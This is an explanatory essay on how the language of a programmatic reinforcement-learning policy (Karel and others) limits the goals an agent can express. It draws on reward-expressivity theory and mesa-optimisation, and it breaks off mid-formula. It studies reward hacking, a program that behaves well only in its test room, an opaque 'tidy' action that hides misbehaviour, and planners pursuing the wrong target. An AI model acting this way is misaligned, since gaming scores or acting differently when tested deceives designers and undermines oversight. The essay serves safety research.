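# How the language an agent's policy is written in limits the goals it can pursue

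## Policies, programs and goals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that determines what it does in each situation. Most policies today are neural networks, so the rule is encoded in thousands or billions of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can interpret. In a smaller line of research, the policy is a program in a small language that people designed for the task, with fixed lists of sensors and actions and a few ways to combine them. Such a language cannot describe every possible behaviour. Whether it excludes bad behaviours in particular depends on what "policy", "program" and "goal" mean, and "goal" is harder to define than it seems.

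### An agent and its score

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the setting with a robot that cleans a home. The robot gains points when it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses points when it breaks one. The home and everything in it make up the environment. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, including where the robot is, where each mug is and which doors are open. An action is something the robot can do next. After each action, the environment passes into a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the robot receives a reward, which is a number.

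The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 for getting a mug to the sink three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. Because chance makes the return vary between runs, researchers judge a policy by its average return, called its value.

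Learning is a search for the policy with the highest value, and the language limits which policies the search can consider. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) writes the problem as a maximisation over a class of policies. For a neural policy, the class contains every setting of the weights in a given network design. For a programmatic policy, it contains every program that a given language permits. The class can change while the environment and the reward stay the same.

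### The Karel language

A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small programming language for one kind of task. A common example is Karel, which Richard Pattis created around 1981 to teach beginners to program. Karel programs steer a robot around a grid of squares, where some squares have walls between them and some hold markers. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted Karel into a language for policies that a computer finds from reward alone. The grammar below follows the one in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026), with the punctuation tidied.

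```
program    ::=  run: statement
statement  ::=  action
             |  statement; statement
             |  if condition: statement
             |  if condition: statement else: statement
             |  while condition: statement
             |  repeat n times: statement
condition  ::=  test  |  not test
test       ::=  frontIsClear | leftIsClear | rightIsClear
             |  markersPresent | noMarkersPresent
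action     ::=  move | turnLeft | turnRight
             |  putMarker | pickMarker
```

The sign `::=` means "can be" and the upright bar means "or". You build a program by starting from the first line and replacing words with their permitted forms until only actions, tests and control words remain. The ready-made actions and tests are the language's primitives. The test frontIsClear is true when no wall stands directly ahead, and markersPresent is true when a marker lies on the robot's own square. *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (2019) notes that the language has no variables or auxiliary functions, so a program has nowhere to store a number. Versions differ slightly. Rajabpour and colleagues cap the repeat count at 19, while *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) allows any count up to infinity.

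Here is a program of three lines:

```
while frontIsClear:
    if markersPresent: pickMarker
    move
```

In plain English, the program reads, "As long as there is no wall ahead, pick up a marker if there is one here, then take a step." If the robot starts at the left end of a corridor of five squares, facing right, with single markers on the second, fourth and fifth squares, it collects the first two markers and steps to the fifth square. There is now a wall ahead, so the loop ends and the last marker stays on the floor. Anyone who reads the program slowly can find this mistake without running it, but watching the robot won't reveal it if the last square is empty in every corridor observed.

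The list of tests matters as much as the list of actions because, as Rajabpour and colleagues stress, it determines what the agent can observe. This robot cannot see a marker across the room. It also cannot tell north from south, because the policy language leaves out the compass tests included in classroom versions of Karel. If two rooms give the same results on these five tests at every step of a program's run, the program will take the same actions in both.

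A program and a policy are not quite the same thing. Trivedi and colleagues note that different programs can behave identically, as "repeat 2 times: move" and "move; move" do. The policy set is what matters for safety. It contains all the behaviours that programs in the language can produce in a given environment, and it is smaller than the set of programs. In the textbook definition, a policy depends only on the current state, but a running program's next action also depends on which line it has reached. The program "turnLeft; turnRight; move" can do different things on the same square facing the same way, so even a language without variables provides a little memory.

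For the contrast with a neural policy, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, offer a conveniently tiny case. CartPole is a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Their program pushes left if

−0.16 − 0.31·(cart position) − 2.1·(cart velocity) − 6.6·(pole angle) − 2.3·(angular velocity)

is above zero, and right otherwise. It earns the maximum score of 500. The reader can also see why it works: when the pole leans right, the angle is positive, the sum drops, and the cart moves right, back under the pole. A typical neural policy would take in the same four numbers and pass them through layers of weighted sums before an action comes out. It might balance the pole equally well, but it would offer no line to point at. (The one-line program is itself a neural network with a single unit, so the border between the two kinds of policy is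 less sharp than the names suggest. Size does a lot of the work.)

Designers often keep these languages small for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) gives two reasons for using a simple language: portability and efficient search, since a smaller language leaves fewer possible programs to search. Any safety this brings is a by-product, and a language trimmed to speed up search may still contain dangerous parts.

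### Two ways to have a goal

Saying that a policy "expresses" a goal can mean either that its behaviour scores well on that goal or that the policy contains a description of the goal and works towards it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) divide research on goal-directedness along this line, into behavioural and mechanistic approaches, and doubt that either yields an objective measure.

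*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures goal-directedness from behaviour, by how well the assumption that an agent is optimising some score predicts what it does. Its example is a mouse in a grid, with a score of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. A mouse that heads for the cheese fits the assumption, while one that wanders at random does not. Even a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese can count as just as goal-directed as one that reliably finds it, since neither result looks accidental. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate a weakness of this approach by removing the cheese. Every walk through the grid is then equally good, and wandering can't be distinguished from looking for cheese.

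The mechanistic sense of "goal" is stricter. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) defines a goal as a representation that combines with knowledge about the world to guide behaviour, and describes a classic test for one. Researchers let a rat learn where the water is in a maze, then move the water. They take it as evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops going to the old spot, and of a habit if it keeps going there.

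Two Karel programs show the difference, or the beginnings of it. The first is "move; move; turnLeft; move; pickMarker". It reaches a marker in one particular place, and if someone moves the marker, the robot walks to the old square anyway. The second resembles the openings of programs in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024):

```
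while noMarkersPresent:
    if frontIsClear: move
    else: turnLeft
pickMarker
```

This program tests whether the robot has found the marker and keeps the robot moving until it has. In an empty rectangular room, the robot will find a marker anywhere along the walls. If the marker is in the middle of the floor, away from the robot's first straight line, the robot circles the room forever. The program can test for success but has no way to work out where the marker might be. Whether that counts as having a goal is a matter of degree.

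Finding out what goal a neural network represents requires tools for measuring its internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grid worlds and trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, to recover what the model represented. They found a rough map with the agent's position and the goal's location, and traces of plans several steps long. They looked inside the model because behaviour can mislead. A system with the wrong internal goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal.

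The behavioural sense, meanwhile, is very easy to satisfy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in one line that every policy is optimal for some reward. For any given policy, let the reward be 0 whenever the agent takes an action that the policy might take in that state, and −1 otherwise. No return can exceed 0, and the policy always gets 0, so it is optimal. For example, a Karel robot that turns left until the battery dies is optimal for a reward for turning left. Every policy is also optimal for a constant reward, because all policies then get the same return. Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour have faced this problem from the start. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

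The claim that every program in a language pursues some goal is therefore true but uninformative. Saying that a program pursues its designer's intended goal is equally uninformative if the only evidence is that its behaviour is consistent with that goal. It is more useful to choose a goal first and then ask whether the language can express it. A goal is expressible in a language when some permitted program achieves it about as well as an unrestricted policy could. If no permitted program does, the language limits how well an agent can achieve that goal.

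Some sensible goals, however, cannot be expressed as rewards on single steps, whatever language the policy is written in. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that in any finite environment, there is some way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no such reward can match. Imagine two rooms and two buttons, where button A always leads to room A and button B to room B, and the agent starts in either room with equal chance. The instruction is "press the same button everywhere, either one". Two policies obey it, and two mixed policies press different buttons in different rooms. No reward on single steps puts both obedient policies above both mixed ones. If the obedient policies tie for best, each button must be a best choice in each room, so the mixed policies are also best. If one obedient policy is worse than the other, changing its button in one of the rooms will produce a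 mixed policy that beats it.

### What the designer wants and what the score pays for

The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the score used to select the agent. The two are seldom identical, because what the designer wants is hard to write down. In a cleaning example from Dharna and colleagues, the designer wants everything in its proper place but the reward counts visible clutter, so the robot may shove things under the table. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designer did not intend. Skalse and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of racing. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) deliberately builds a gap between the two rewards into a small world, which makes it possible to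 measure exactly how much a remedy helps.

Some researchers use the two names for different things, though the core idea is the same. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates "reward hacking" with exploits that a model learns in training, and separately studies exploits that appear after deployment.

Misaligned behaviour is the broader term, covering any behaviour that competently serves something other than what the designer wants, whether or not a faulty proxy is to blame. The definition requires competence because, as Arghal and colleagues warn, an agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability, and such a failure is weak evidence about its goals. A cleaning robot that bumps into walls is just bad at cleaning, while one that hides the mugs may be competently pursuing a different goal.

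### Ruled out, made less likely, or hidden

Suppose a designer wants Karel to clear a room of markers and pays one point for each marker picked up. The language permits this program:

```
while markersPresent:
    pickMarker
    putMarker
```

Started on a square with one marker, it earns 50 points in 100 actions and leaves the room exactly as dirty as before.

If putMarker is deleted from the grammar, a marker that the robot picks up can never return to the floor, so each marker yields at most one point and the score equals the number of markers removed. No permitted program of any length can use the trick, so no amount of searching will find one that does. The restriction also rules out legitimate uses of putMarker. One of the standard Karel tasks that Moraes and colleagues describe is to place a marker in each corner of the room, which no program in the smaller language can do.

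Suppose the designer restores putMarker, corrects the score to count the markers left on the floor at the end, and tests programs in only one room. The language can express a program that follows the walls to check whether it is in that room, cleans well if it is, and scatters markers everywhere if it is not. This program would pass every test. But because the language provides no map or variables, recognising a room takes many nested ifs, while a plain sweeping loop needs only a few lines. A search that tries short programs first will probably return the sweeping loop. The restriction makes the bad behaviour less likely here, but this protection also depends on the search and may disappear if the search changes. Short programs are not always well behaved, either. The marker-juggling loop above is shorter than most programs that actually clean the room, and the same search would have found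 it early under the old score.

The third possibility is nastier. The designer gets tired of fiddling with single markers and adds a ready-made action called tidy. It is a small neural network, trained until no marker remains on the robot's square after each call. Say that all the markers lie in the row along one wall, and that the robot starts at the end of that row with the wall on its right. The search returns this:

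```
while frontIsClear:
    tidy
    move
tidy
```

The last line handles the final square, which the corridor program missed, so a careful reader will find nothing wrong. But `tidy` has learned to nudge each marker onto the square to the robot's left, and after a full pass along the wall every marker is still in the room, one row over. The restriction has hidden the misbehaviour from anyone reading the program without removing it. The designer is arguably worse off than with a policy that was one big network, since nobody would have expected to rule out misbehaviour by reading a network.

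## How a grammar limits the goals a policy can serve

A grammar limits the goals a policy can serve only by limiting the behaviours its programs can produce. In the Karel grammar, programs are built from actions, tests and control words. What these programs can do depends on which actions exist, which situations the tests can tell apart, and how much a program can remember while it runs.

### Actions, sensors and memory

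Deleting an action sometimes has little effect. A robot without turnRight can turn left three times instead and still reach every square it could reach before, only later. If a marker worth 10 points lies on the square to the robot's right and the discount factor is 0.9, a robot with turnRight picks up the marker on its third action and earns 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. Without turnRight, it picks up the marker on its fifth action and earns 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6. Deleting putMarker has a much larger effect, because no combination of the other four actions puts a marker on the floor. A designer who wants to rule out an outcome therefore has to check what the remaining actions can do together.

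Karel's tests limit behaviour in a different way. There are five, but noMarkersPresent is the opposite of markersPresent, so only four are independent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible observations. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it can be written as a table that assigns one of five actions to each observation. If the policy is deterministic, there are 5¹⁶ such tables, or about 1.5 × 10¹¹. A program can express any of them with 15 nested if-else statements inside repeat loops.

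A policy that saw the robot's exact position and direction would have far more options than one that sees only the test results. On an 8×8 grid the robot can stand on 64 squares and face four ways, which makes 256 states even without counting the markers. A table with 256 rows allows 5²⁵⁶ policies, about 10¹⁷⁹. The tests allow far fewer because they give the same results in most states. In an empty room, 168 of the 256 states have no marker and no wall ahead, to the left or to the right, so a memoryless policy has to take the same action in all of them.

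Some goals disappear as a result. Put the robot in the south-west corner of an empty room, facing east, with no markers to drop, and ask it to stop in the north-east corner. If it walks along the wall, it first reaches the south-east corner, with a wall ahead and another on its right. It turns left, follows the next wall, and reaches the north-east corner, again with a wall ahead and another on its right. A memoryless policy that would stop at the second corner has already stopped at the first. Going round the other way leads to the same trouble in the north-west corner. A loop with a counter solves it:

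```
repeat 2 times:
    while frontIsClear: move
    turnLeft
```

The first pass takes the robot to the south-east corner and the second to the north-east. The tests give the same results in both corners, but the loop has a different number of passes left.

Rajabpour and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a standard Karel task, climbing a staircase. A state on the way up and one on the way down can give identical sensor readings. They gave a neural policy a small memory by adding its last action to the observation, which increases the number of possible inputs from 16 to 80. Modes are another way to add memory. They describe a policy for leaving a parking space that steers forward and to the left in one mode and backward and to the right in another, switching when the car gets too close to its neighbour. With Karel's sensors and two modes, a policy assigns one of five actions and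 one of two next modes to each of the 32 combinations of mode and observation. That allows 10³² possible state machines, although many of them behave identically.

One can prove that a language has enough memory for a whole class of environments. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) studied flat maps divided into regions, where each region allows movement only in certain directions. Their simplest language assigns one direction to each region. This is enough for a map where the route spirals inwards to the target, but not for one where the shortest route crosses a triangular region twice, first to the right and later to the left. They then allowed instructions of the form "do this until you reach that edge", so that the current line of the program records the agent's stage in the journey. They proved that this richer language contains an optimal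 program for maps of this kind, and put an upper bound on the program's size.

A running Karel program keeps track only of its current line and the number of passes left in its loops, so any one program has finitely many internal states. Suppose the robot starts somewhere in a corridor, facing east, and must touch the east wall and return to its starting square. In a corridor of eight squares, a long enough program can do this with a separate branch for each distance, but no single program works for every corridor. If the corridor has more squares than the program has internal states, at least two starting squares will bring the robot to the east wall in the same state. The robot then does the same thing in both cases and ends on the same square, which must be wrong for one of them. A robot that can drop a marker avoids this problem by marking its starting square. Rajabpour and colleagues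 point to a more practical case, finding the shortest path through an open maze with few walls. This requires a record of the squares already visited, such as a stack or a queue, and Karel has neither.

Memory cannot always make up for missing sensors either. The counting loop worked because the robot started in a known corner. Suppose it instead starts in a random corner of a square room, always with a wall on its right and open floor ahead. The four starts give identical readings at every step, so any program takes the same actions from each. The four runs differ only by quarter-turn rotations, so at most one can end in the north-east corner, and no Karel program of any length can succeed more than one time in four.

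### Measuring the shortfall

The previous section called a goal expressible when some permitted program achieves it about as well as an unrestricted policy could. The gap between the two is the goal's shortfall:

shortfall = (highest value of any policy) − (highest value of any policy in the policy set)

If ending in the north-east corner earns 1 point, a robot with a compass earns 1 point in the square room and the best Karel program earns ¼. The shortfall is ¾, so the goal is not expressible by any reasonable standard. For the robot that lost turnRight, the shortfall is 8.1 − 6.6, or about 1.5 points. Whether that counts as "about as well" depends on how much the designer values speed. Shortfalls also depend on the environment. The corner goal has a shortfall of zero when the robot always starts in the south-west.

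The definition applies equally to good and bad goals. Leaving out the compass makes it hard to send the robot to the north-east corner, whether that corner holds a charging point or a flight of stairs. A large shortfall on a bad goal does not guarantee safety, however. A program that walks from corner to corner cannot aim for the stairs, but from a random start it will still end there a quarter of the time.

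Longer programs reduce some shortfalls. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which develops a policy language for scheduling problems, proves that the gap between the best program and the best possible policy shrinks exponentially as the permitted depth of the program grows. Intuitively, each extra level of nested tests can double the number of groups into which a program sorts the states. The proof relies on a geometric assumption about how programs divide up the states. Whether that assumption holds depends on the sensors, because no amount of depth can separate two states that always give the same readings. In the square room, the shortfall stays at ¾ however long the programs get.

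A language's shortfall is hard to measure by experiment because researchers seldom know the best program the language permits, only the best one they have found. Hu and colleagues, for example, used a language of if-else statements with a fixed maximum depth to test an earlier method, which trains a weighted blend of many programs and then keeps only the most likely one. On a simulated control task called Ant RandomGoal, performance fell sharply when the other programs were discarded, and a second training phase as long as the first did not restore it. At least part of this drop probably came from choosing a poor program rather than from a lack of good ones, because Hu and colleagues also trained policies in the same language by gradually pushing the blend towards a single program, and they report results comparable to neural policies across their tasks.

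### When two goals become one

A restriction can also erase the difference between two goals. Abel and Ho propose that the meaning of a reward is the preference over policies that it produces. Doubling every reward doesn't change that preference, so the goal stays the same. Less obvious changes can also leave the best policy unchanged. In one of their examples, a runner with a distant marathon goal adds a daily reward for beating yesterday's time. This doesn't change the best policy if the runner also adds the right penalty for getting slower. Without that penalty, the best plan is to slow down and speed up forever.

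Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call two rewards equivalent when they rank all policies in the same order. A restricted language leaves only the permitted programs to rank, so two rewards' rankings can differ on fewer comparisons and more rewards become equivalent.

Suppose, for example, that each marker in a room is equally likely to be red or blue. Karel has no test for colour, so on average half the markers any Karel program removes will be red and half blue. If the designer wants the red markers removed but mistakenly writes a score that rewards removing blue ones, the mistaken score and the intended one give every program the same expected value. Selecting programs by the mistaken score therefore returns the same programs as selecting by the intended one.

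As long as the language has no colour test, the mistake is harmless, but the designer also can't tell which colour the score rewards by watching the robot. If somebody later adds a colour test, the same score will favour programs that take the blue markers and leave the red ones.

The same restriction can make a goal meaningless. If the score adds 1 point for each red marker removed and subtracts 1 point for each blue one, every Karel program averages zero, so the score gives no reason to prefer one program over another. In a room with ten markers, a robot that could see colour would average 5 points, so the shortfall is 5 points.

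Merging two goals can be what a designer needs. In the previous section, deleting putMarker helped by making the faulty score agree with the number of markers removed. Theorems about when a smaller policy set makes a flawed reward safe show how far a designer can rely on this. Deleting the action helps because the two scores then agree in every run. Merging is more worrying when it results from a missing sensor, because the scores then agree only on average, and only while the colours are evenly mixed. In a room with only blue markers, the robot's work achieves nothing for a designer who wanted the red ones removed.

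### What a reward can express

All of the limits so far come from the policy language. The goal is also written in a language, usually one of rewards for single steps, which cannot express some goals. The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse because both result in an agent that fails to do what the designer wants.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates them with a story about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice decides what she wants, then translates it into rewards for Bob. She may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive or represent. The paper studies Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Alice can define her task by naming a set of acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions that runs produce. A ranking of trajectories could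 capture a request such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point within twenty".

For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no matching Markov reward. The previous section's instruction to press the same button everywhere is an example of the first form. Their own simplest example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies obey it: always left, always right, always up and always down. If the agent can start on any square, no Markov reward puts all four above every policy that mixes directions, for the same reason as with the buttons.

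A short Karel program, "while frontIsClear: move", can do this task by moving in one direction until it meets a wall, even though the language of rewards cannot describe the goal. By contrast, a single reward perfectly describes the goal of reaching the north-east corner, but no Karel program can reliably get there from an unknown start.

Gaps in the language of rewards also appear in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting, and used an algorithm to check whether any Markov reward fitted each set. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies with policies that differ from them by one action, and searches for a reward that ranks every acceptable policy higher. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward. Failures became more common as the policies in a set grew less alike, which makes sense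 because mixing very different policies produces many unwanted hybrids. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Whether a Markov reward can express a task depends on what counts as expressing it. Skalse and Abate show that if a task is just one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They think this standard is too weak, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly. Under this stricter standard, they find that Markov rewards fail for almost all tasks of three common types.

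A single Markov reward cannot express some tasks with several objectives. For example, a designer might judge a robot that cleans two rooms by the room where it removes fewer markers. One policy removes 10 markers from the first room and none from the second, another does the reverse, and a third removes 4 from each. The designer prefers the third. A single reward would have to weight the rooms by positive numbers w₁ and w₂. The third policy would then receive 4(w₁ + w₂), while the better of the other two would receive at least 5(w₁ + w₂), so no choice of weights puts the third policy first. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a Markov reward can express a task with several objectives only when the task amounts to a weighted sum of them.

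Another type of goal involves risk. In Skalse and Abate's example, a designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by making each extra unit of money count for less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot express caution in the same way. If a second reward ranks all conceivable trajectories the same way as the first, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then its returns are the first reward's returns stretched and shifted, so the gamble still has the higher average.

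The remaining type of task concerns what the agent could do, rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise it for entering them. No single reward does this in every environment, because the list depends on the environment's layout. This is a serious gap for safety, since instructions to avoid irreversible steps often take this form.

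Switching to another way of specifying objectives helps with some tasks but not all. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of policies each can produce. Several of the practical ones can each express a task that the others cannot. A few very general ones can express everything that the narrower ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no current technique can optimise them in general.

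### Repairing the reward with a richer state

Designers can add memory to a reward, much as they can to a policy. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) considers an agent that can reach the same state after either of two subtasks, when the designer wants its next subtask to depend on which one it did. A reward based only on the current state and action can't express this preference, because it gives each action the same value in both cases. Adding the previous subtask to the reward's inputs solves the problem.

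A reward machine is a more systematic version of this idea. It is a finite-state machine whose mode changes when certain events happen and helps determine the reward. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), a robot earns 1 point for reaching an office, but if it breaks a decoration on the way, the machine enters a final mode that gives no reward. The reward depends on history, but it becomes Markov again if the state includes the machine's mode. Like a Karel program, a reward machine has only finitely many modes, so it cannot count how often the agent has reached some state. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) removes this limit by describing rewards in a stronger language that can express counting.

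*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the most complete answer to how many of the failures a richer state can repair. It describes a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries over histories. It proves that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four of the axioms are the classical conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth requires, roughly, that putting the same step in front of two possible futures may weaken the preference between them but cannot reverse it.

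The instruction to press the same button everywhere breaks the fifth axiom, because a future with more presses of A is better after a first press of A but worse after a first press of B. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) showed in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* that a richer state resolves this kind of counterexample. If the state records the first press, a simple reward for pressing that button again is enough.

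Abel and colleagues' 2021 paper includes another kind of counterexample, in which Alice insists on a particular action in a state that Bob never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such demands because no outcome depends on them. This is reasonable in a fixed environment, but less so if the agent may later move to one where it reaches that state.

Some attitudes to risk can be repaired too. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to add 0 or 1. The designer wants a high average total but penalises variance. Always adding 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with average 1.5 and variance 0.25. Adding the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1, with no variance. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second plan is better, but an agent that has forgotten the first result cannot carry it out.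 Bowling and colleagues repair the example by adding to the state.

Recording more of the history in the state does not help when the goal includes a hard constraint on an average. Suppose a designer wants as much cleaning as possible, provided the robot breaks no more than half a mug on average. A careful plan cleans 6 squares and breaks nothing. A careless plan cleans 10 squares but breaks one mug, which violates the constraint, so the careful plan wins. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot runs at all. The careful plan then averages 3 squares, while the careless plan averages 5 squares and half a mug, which the constraint allows, so the careless plan wins. Mixing both plans with the same third option, not running, has reversed the preference. This violates independence, one of the four classical axioms, and without independence, no score on complete histories can reproduce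 the preference as an average.

Even a successful repair changes only the goal language. The agent in *Reward Machines* has to choose actions based on both its surroundings and the machine's mode, and a Karel program has no test for such a mode. Unless someone adds that test, or the program can track the same events through its own loops, the reward may describe the goal exactly while no permitted program can achieve it.

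## When a program can contain a goal of its own

So far, a goal has counted as expressible if some permitted program scores well on it, however the program works. A program that also contains a description of its target and works out how to reach it can often handle mazes it wasn't tested on. If that target is the wrong one, the program will pursue it just as competently.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on the system's internal workings, not on its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself runs no search, so it is not an optimiser.

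### What a program needs in order to search

To plan a route through a maze before taking a step, a program needs a goal test, which checks whether a square is the target. It also needs a model of the world, such as a map, to predict where each move would lead. It needs storage for the squares it has already considered and the routes to them, and a loop to keep considering squares until it finds the target. Three common kinds of policy differ in how much of this they can contain.

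| | Decision tree | Finite-state machine | General program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal test | On current readings | On current readings | On any square of a stored map |
| Model of the world | None | None, beyond what its modes can encode | A map of any size |
| Storage | None | A fixed number of modes | Lists that grow as needed |
| Loop | None | One pass per action | Any number of passes before acting |

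A decision tree tests a few conditions on the current sensor readings and then selects an action. It can check whether the robot is standing on a marker, but not whether the robot would be standing on one after five more moves. Any planning has to happen earlier, in the process that builds the tree.

The modes of a finite-state machine can record which stage of a plan the agent has reached, as in the parking policy described earlier. They are poorly suited to search, because their number is fixed and mazes can be any size. *Graph Exploration* (2024) recounts Budach's proof that no finite-state machine can explore every maze, and Blum and Kozen's result that two pebbles are enough to overcome this limit. Karel's markers can serve as pebbles, so deleting putMarker removes a form of memory as well as an action. Even with pebbles, the robot has to walk down a corridor to discover that it is a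 dead end, whereas a planner can rule out the same corridor using a map.

### Breadth-first search in SparseMaze

Rajabpour and colleagues turned the open maze mentioned earlier into a Karel task called SparseMaze. Its corridors are two squares wide, so following the right-hand wall is no longer a reliable way to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing. They searched for policies written in Python, a general-purpose language, using a system called FunSearch. In FunSearch, a language model proposes programs and an evolutionary search builds on the ones that score well. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard way to find shortest paths. In outline, the program does this:

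```
queue = [start]
while queue is not empty:
    square = take the first entry from queue
    if square == marker_position: return the route to square
    for each open neighbour not yet visited:
        mark it as visited
        add it to the end of queue, with the route to it
```

The program considers every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on, so no other route to the marker is shorter than the first one it finds. It contains all four ingredients. The map of open squares is the model, the queue and the list of visited squares are the storage, the `while` line is the loop, and the goal test is a single line.

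Replacing `marker_position` in that line with the position of the stairs makes the program find the shortest route to the stairs instead, in any maze, with no further training. Changing a reactive policy's goal takes more work. A table that lists the robot's action for each square of an empty 20×20 room and each direction it might face has 1,600 entries. If the goal moves from one corner to the opposite corner, nearly all of them have to change.

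The program scored 1.00 on both the 20×20 maps used for training and the 100×100 maps. Rajabpour and colleagues also trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. It scored 0.09 on the smaller maps and 0.11 on the larger ones. The network almost never learned the task, so its scores are little evidence of how well it carries a learned skill over to larger maps.

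The comparison is also uneven. The instructions to FunSearch explained how to read the positions of the walls and the goal directly from the environment, and the winning program uses this information. The network appears to have had only Karel's local sensors and its own last action, so some of the gap must come from access to the map rather than from Python. The network's scores are also averages over 30 training runs, while FunSearch ran once. Finally, the language model had little need to invent breadth-first search, since it is a standard textbook algorithm.

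The program also needs the map because breadth-first search, as Rajabpour and colleagues note, assumes that the agent can jump around the maze. Squares that are next to each other in the queue may be far apart on the ground. Suppose a robot without a map starts in the middle of a corridor with ten squares on either side. If it visits the squares in breadth-first order, it goes one square right of the start, one square left, two squares right, two squares left, and so on, which takes 210 steps in total. Walking to one end and then to the other takes 30. The FunSearch program avoids this problem by jumping around its copy of the map and giving the robot only the finished route. Adding variables and lists to Karel while keeping the same five tests is therefore not enough for this kind of planning, because the program would first have to build a map by exploring.

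### When training produces a planner

FunSearch selected programs by their scores alone, and the program it selected runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer search the base optimiser, and they call any optimiser it produces a mesa-optimiser. They worry that the two may have different objectives. In one of their examples, all the doors in the training mazes are red, so an agent that searches for doors gets the same score as one that searches for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will go efficiently to the red objects instead of the doors.

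One factor Hubinger and colleagues discuss is the range of algorithms the learner can represent. Their Alignment Forum version calls this "algorithmic range", while the paper uses the more usual term "model capacity". The older name suits policy languages better. A table with a separate entry for every input can produce any memoryless behaviour, so in one sense its capacity is enormous. But it has nowhere to run a search, so, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, it will never be a mesa-optimiser. They think architectures with memory and a wide choice of computations, such as recurrent networks, are more likely to produce one.

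A preference for short programs also tends to favour programs that plan. Suppose the training environment is a single long maze. A program that lists every turn grows with the length of the route, while a program that can solve any maze stays the same size. A base optimiser that favours short programs may therefore return a general maze solver even though training used only one maze. Penalising running time has the opposite effect, because it favours programs whose answer was worked out in advance. A designer who wants short programs because they are easy to read may thus encourage planners, provided the language can express them.

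Variety in the environment matters too, and Hubinger and colleagues illustrate why with a toy model. Training has a budget of P units of optimisation, where each unit halves the set of candidate policies, and it faces N situations that each need a different policy. It can spend f(x) units on building a planner that contributes x units in whichever situation comes up. It divides the rest of the budget among ready-made reactions, one set per situation. Each situation then receives

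(P − f(x)) / N + x.

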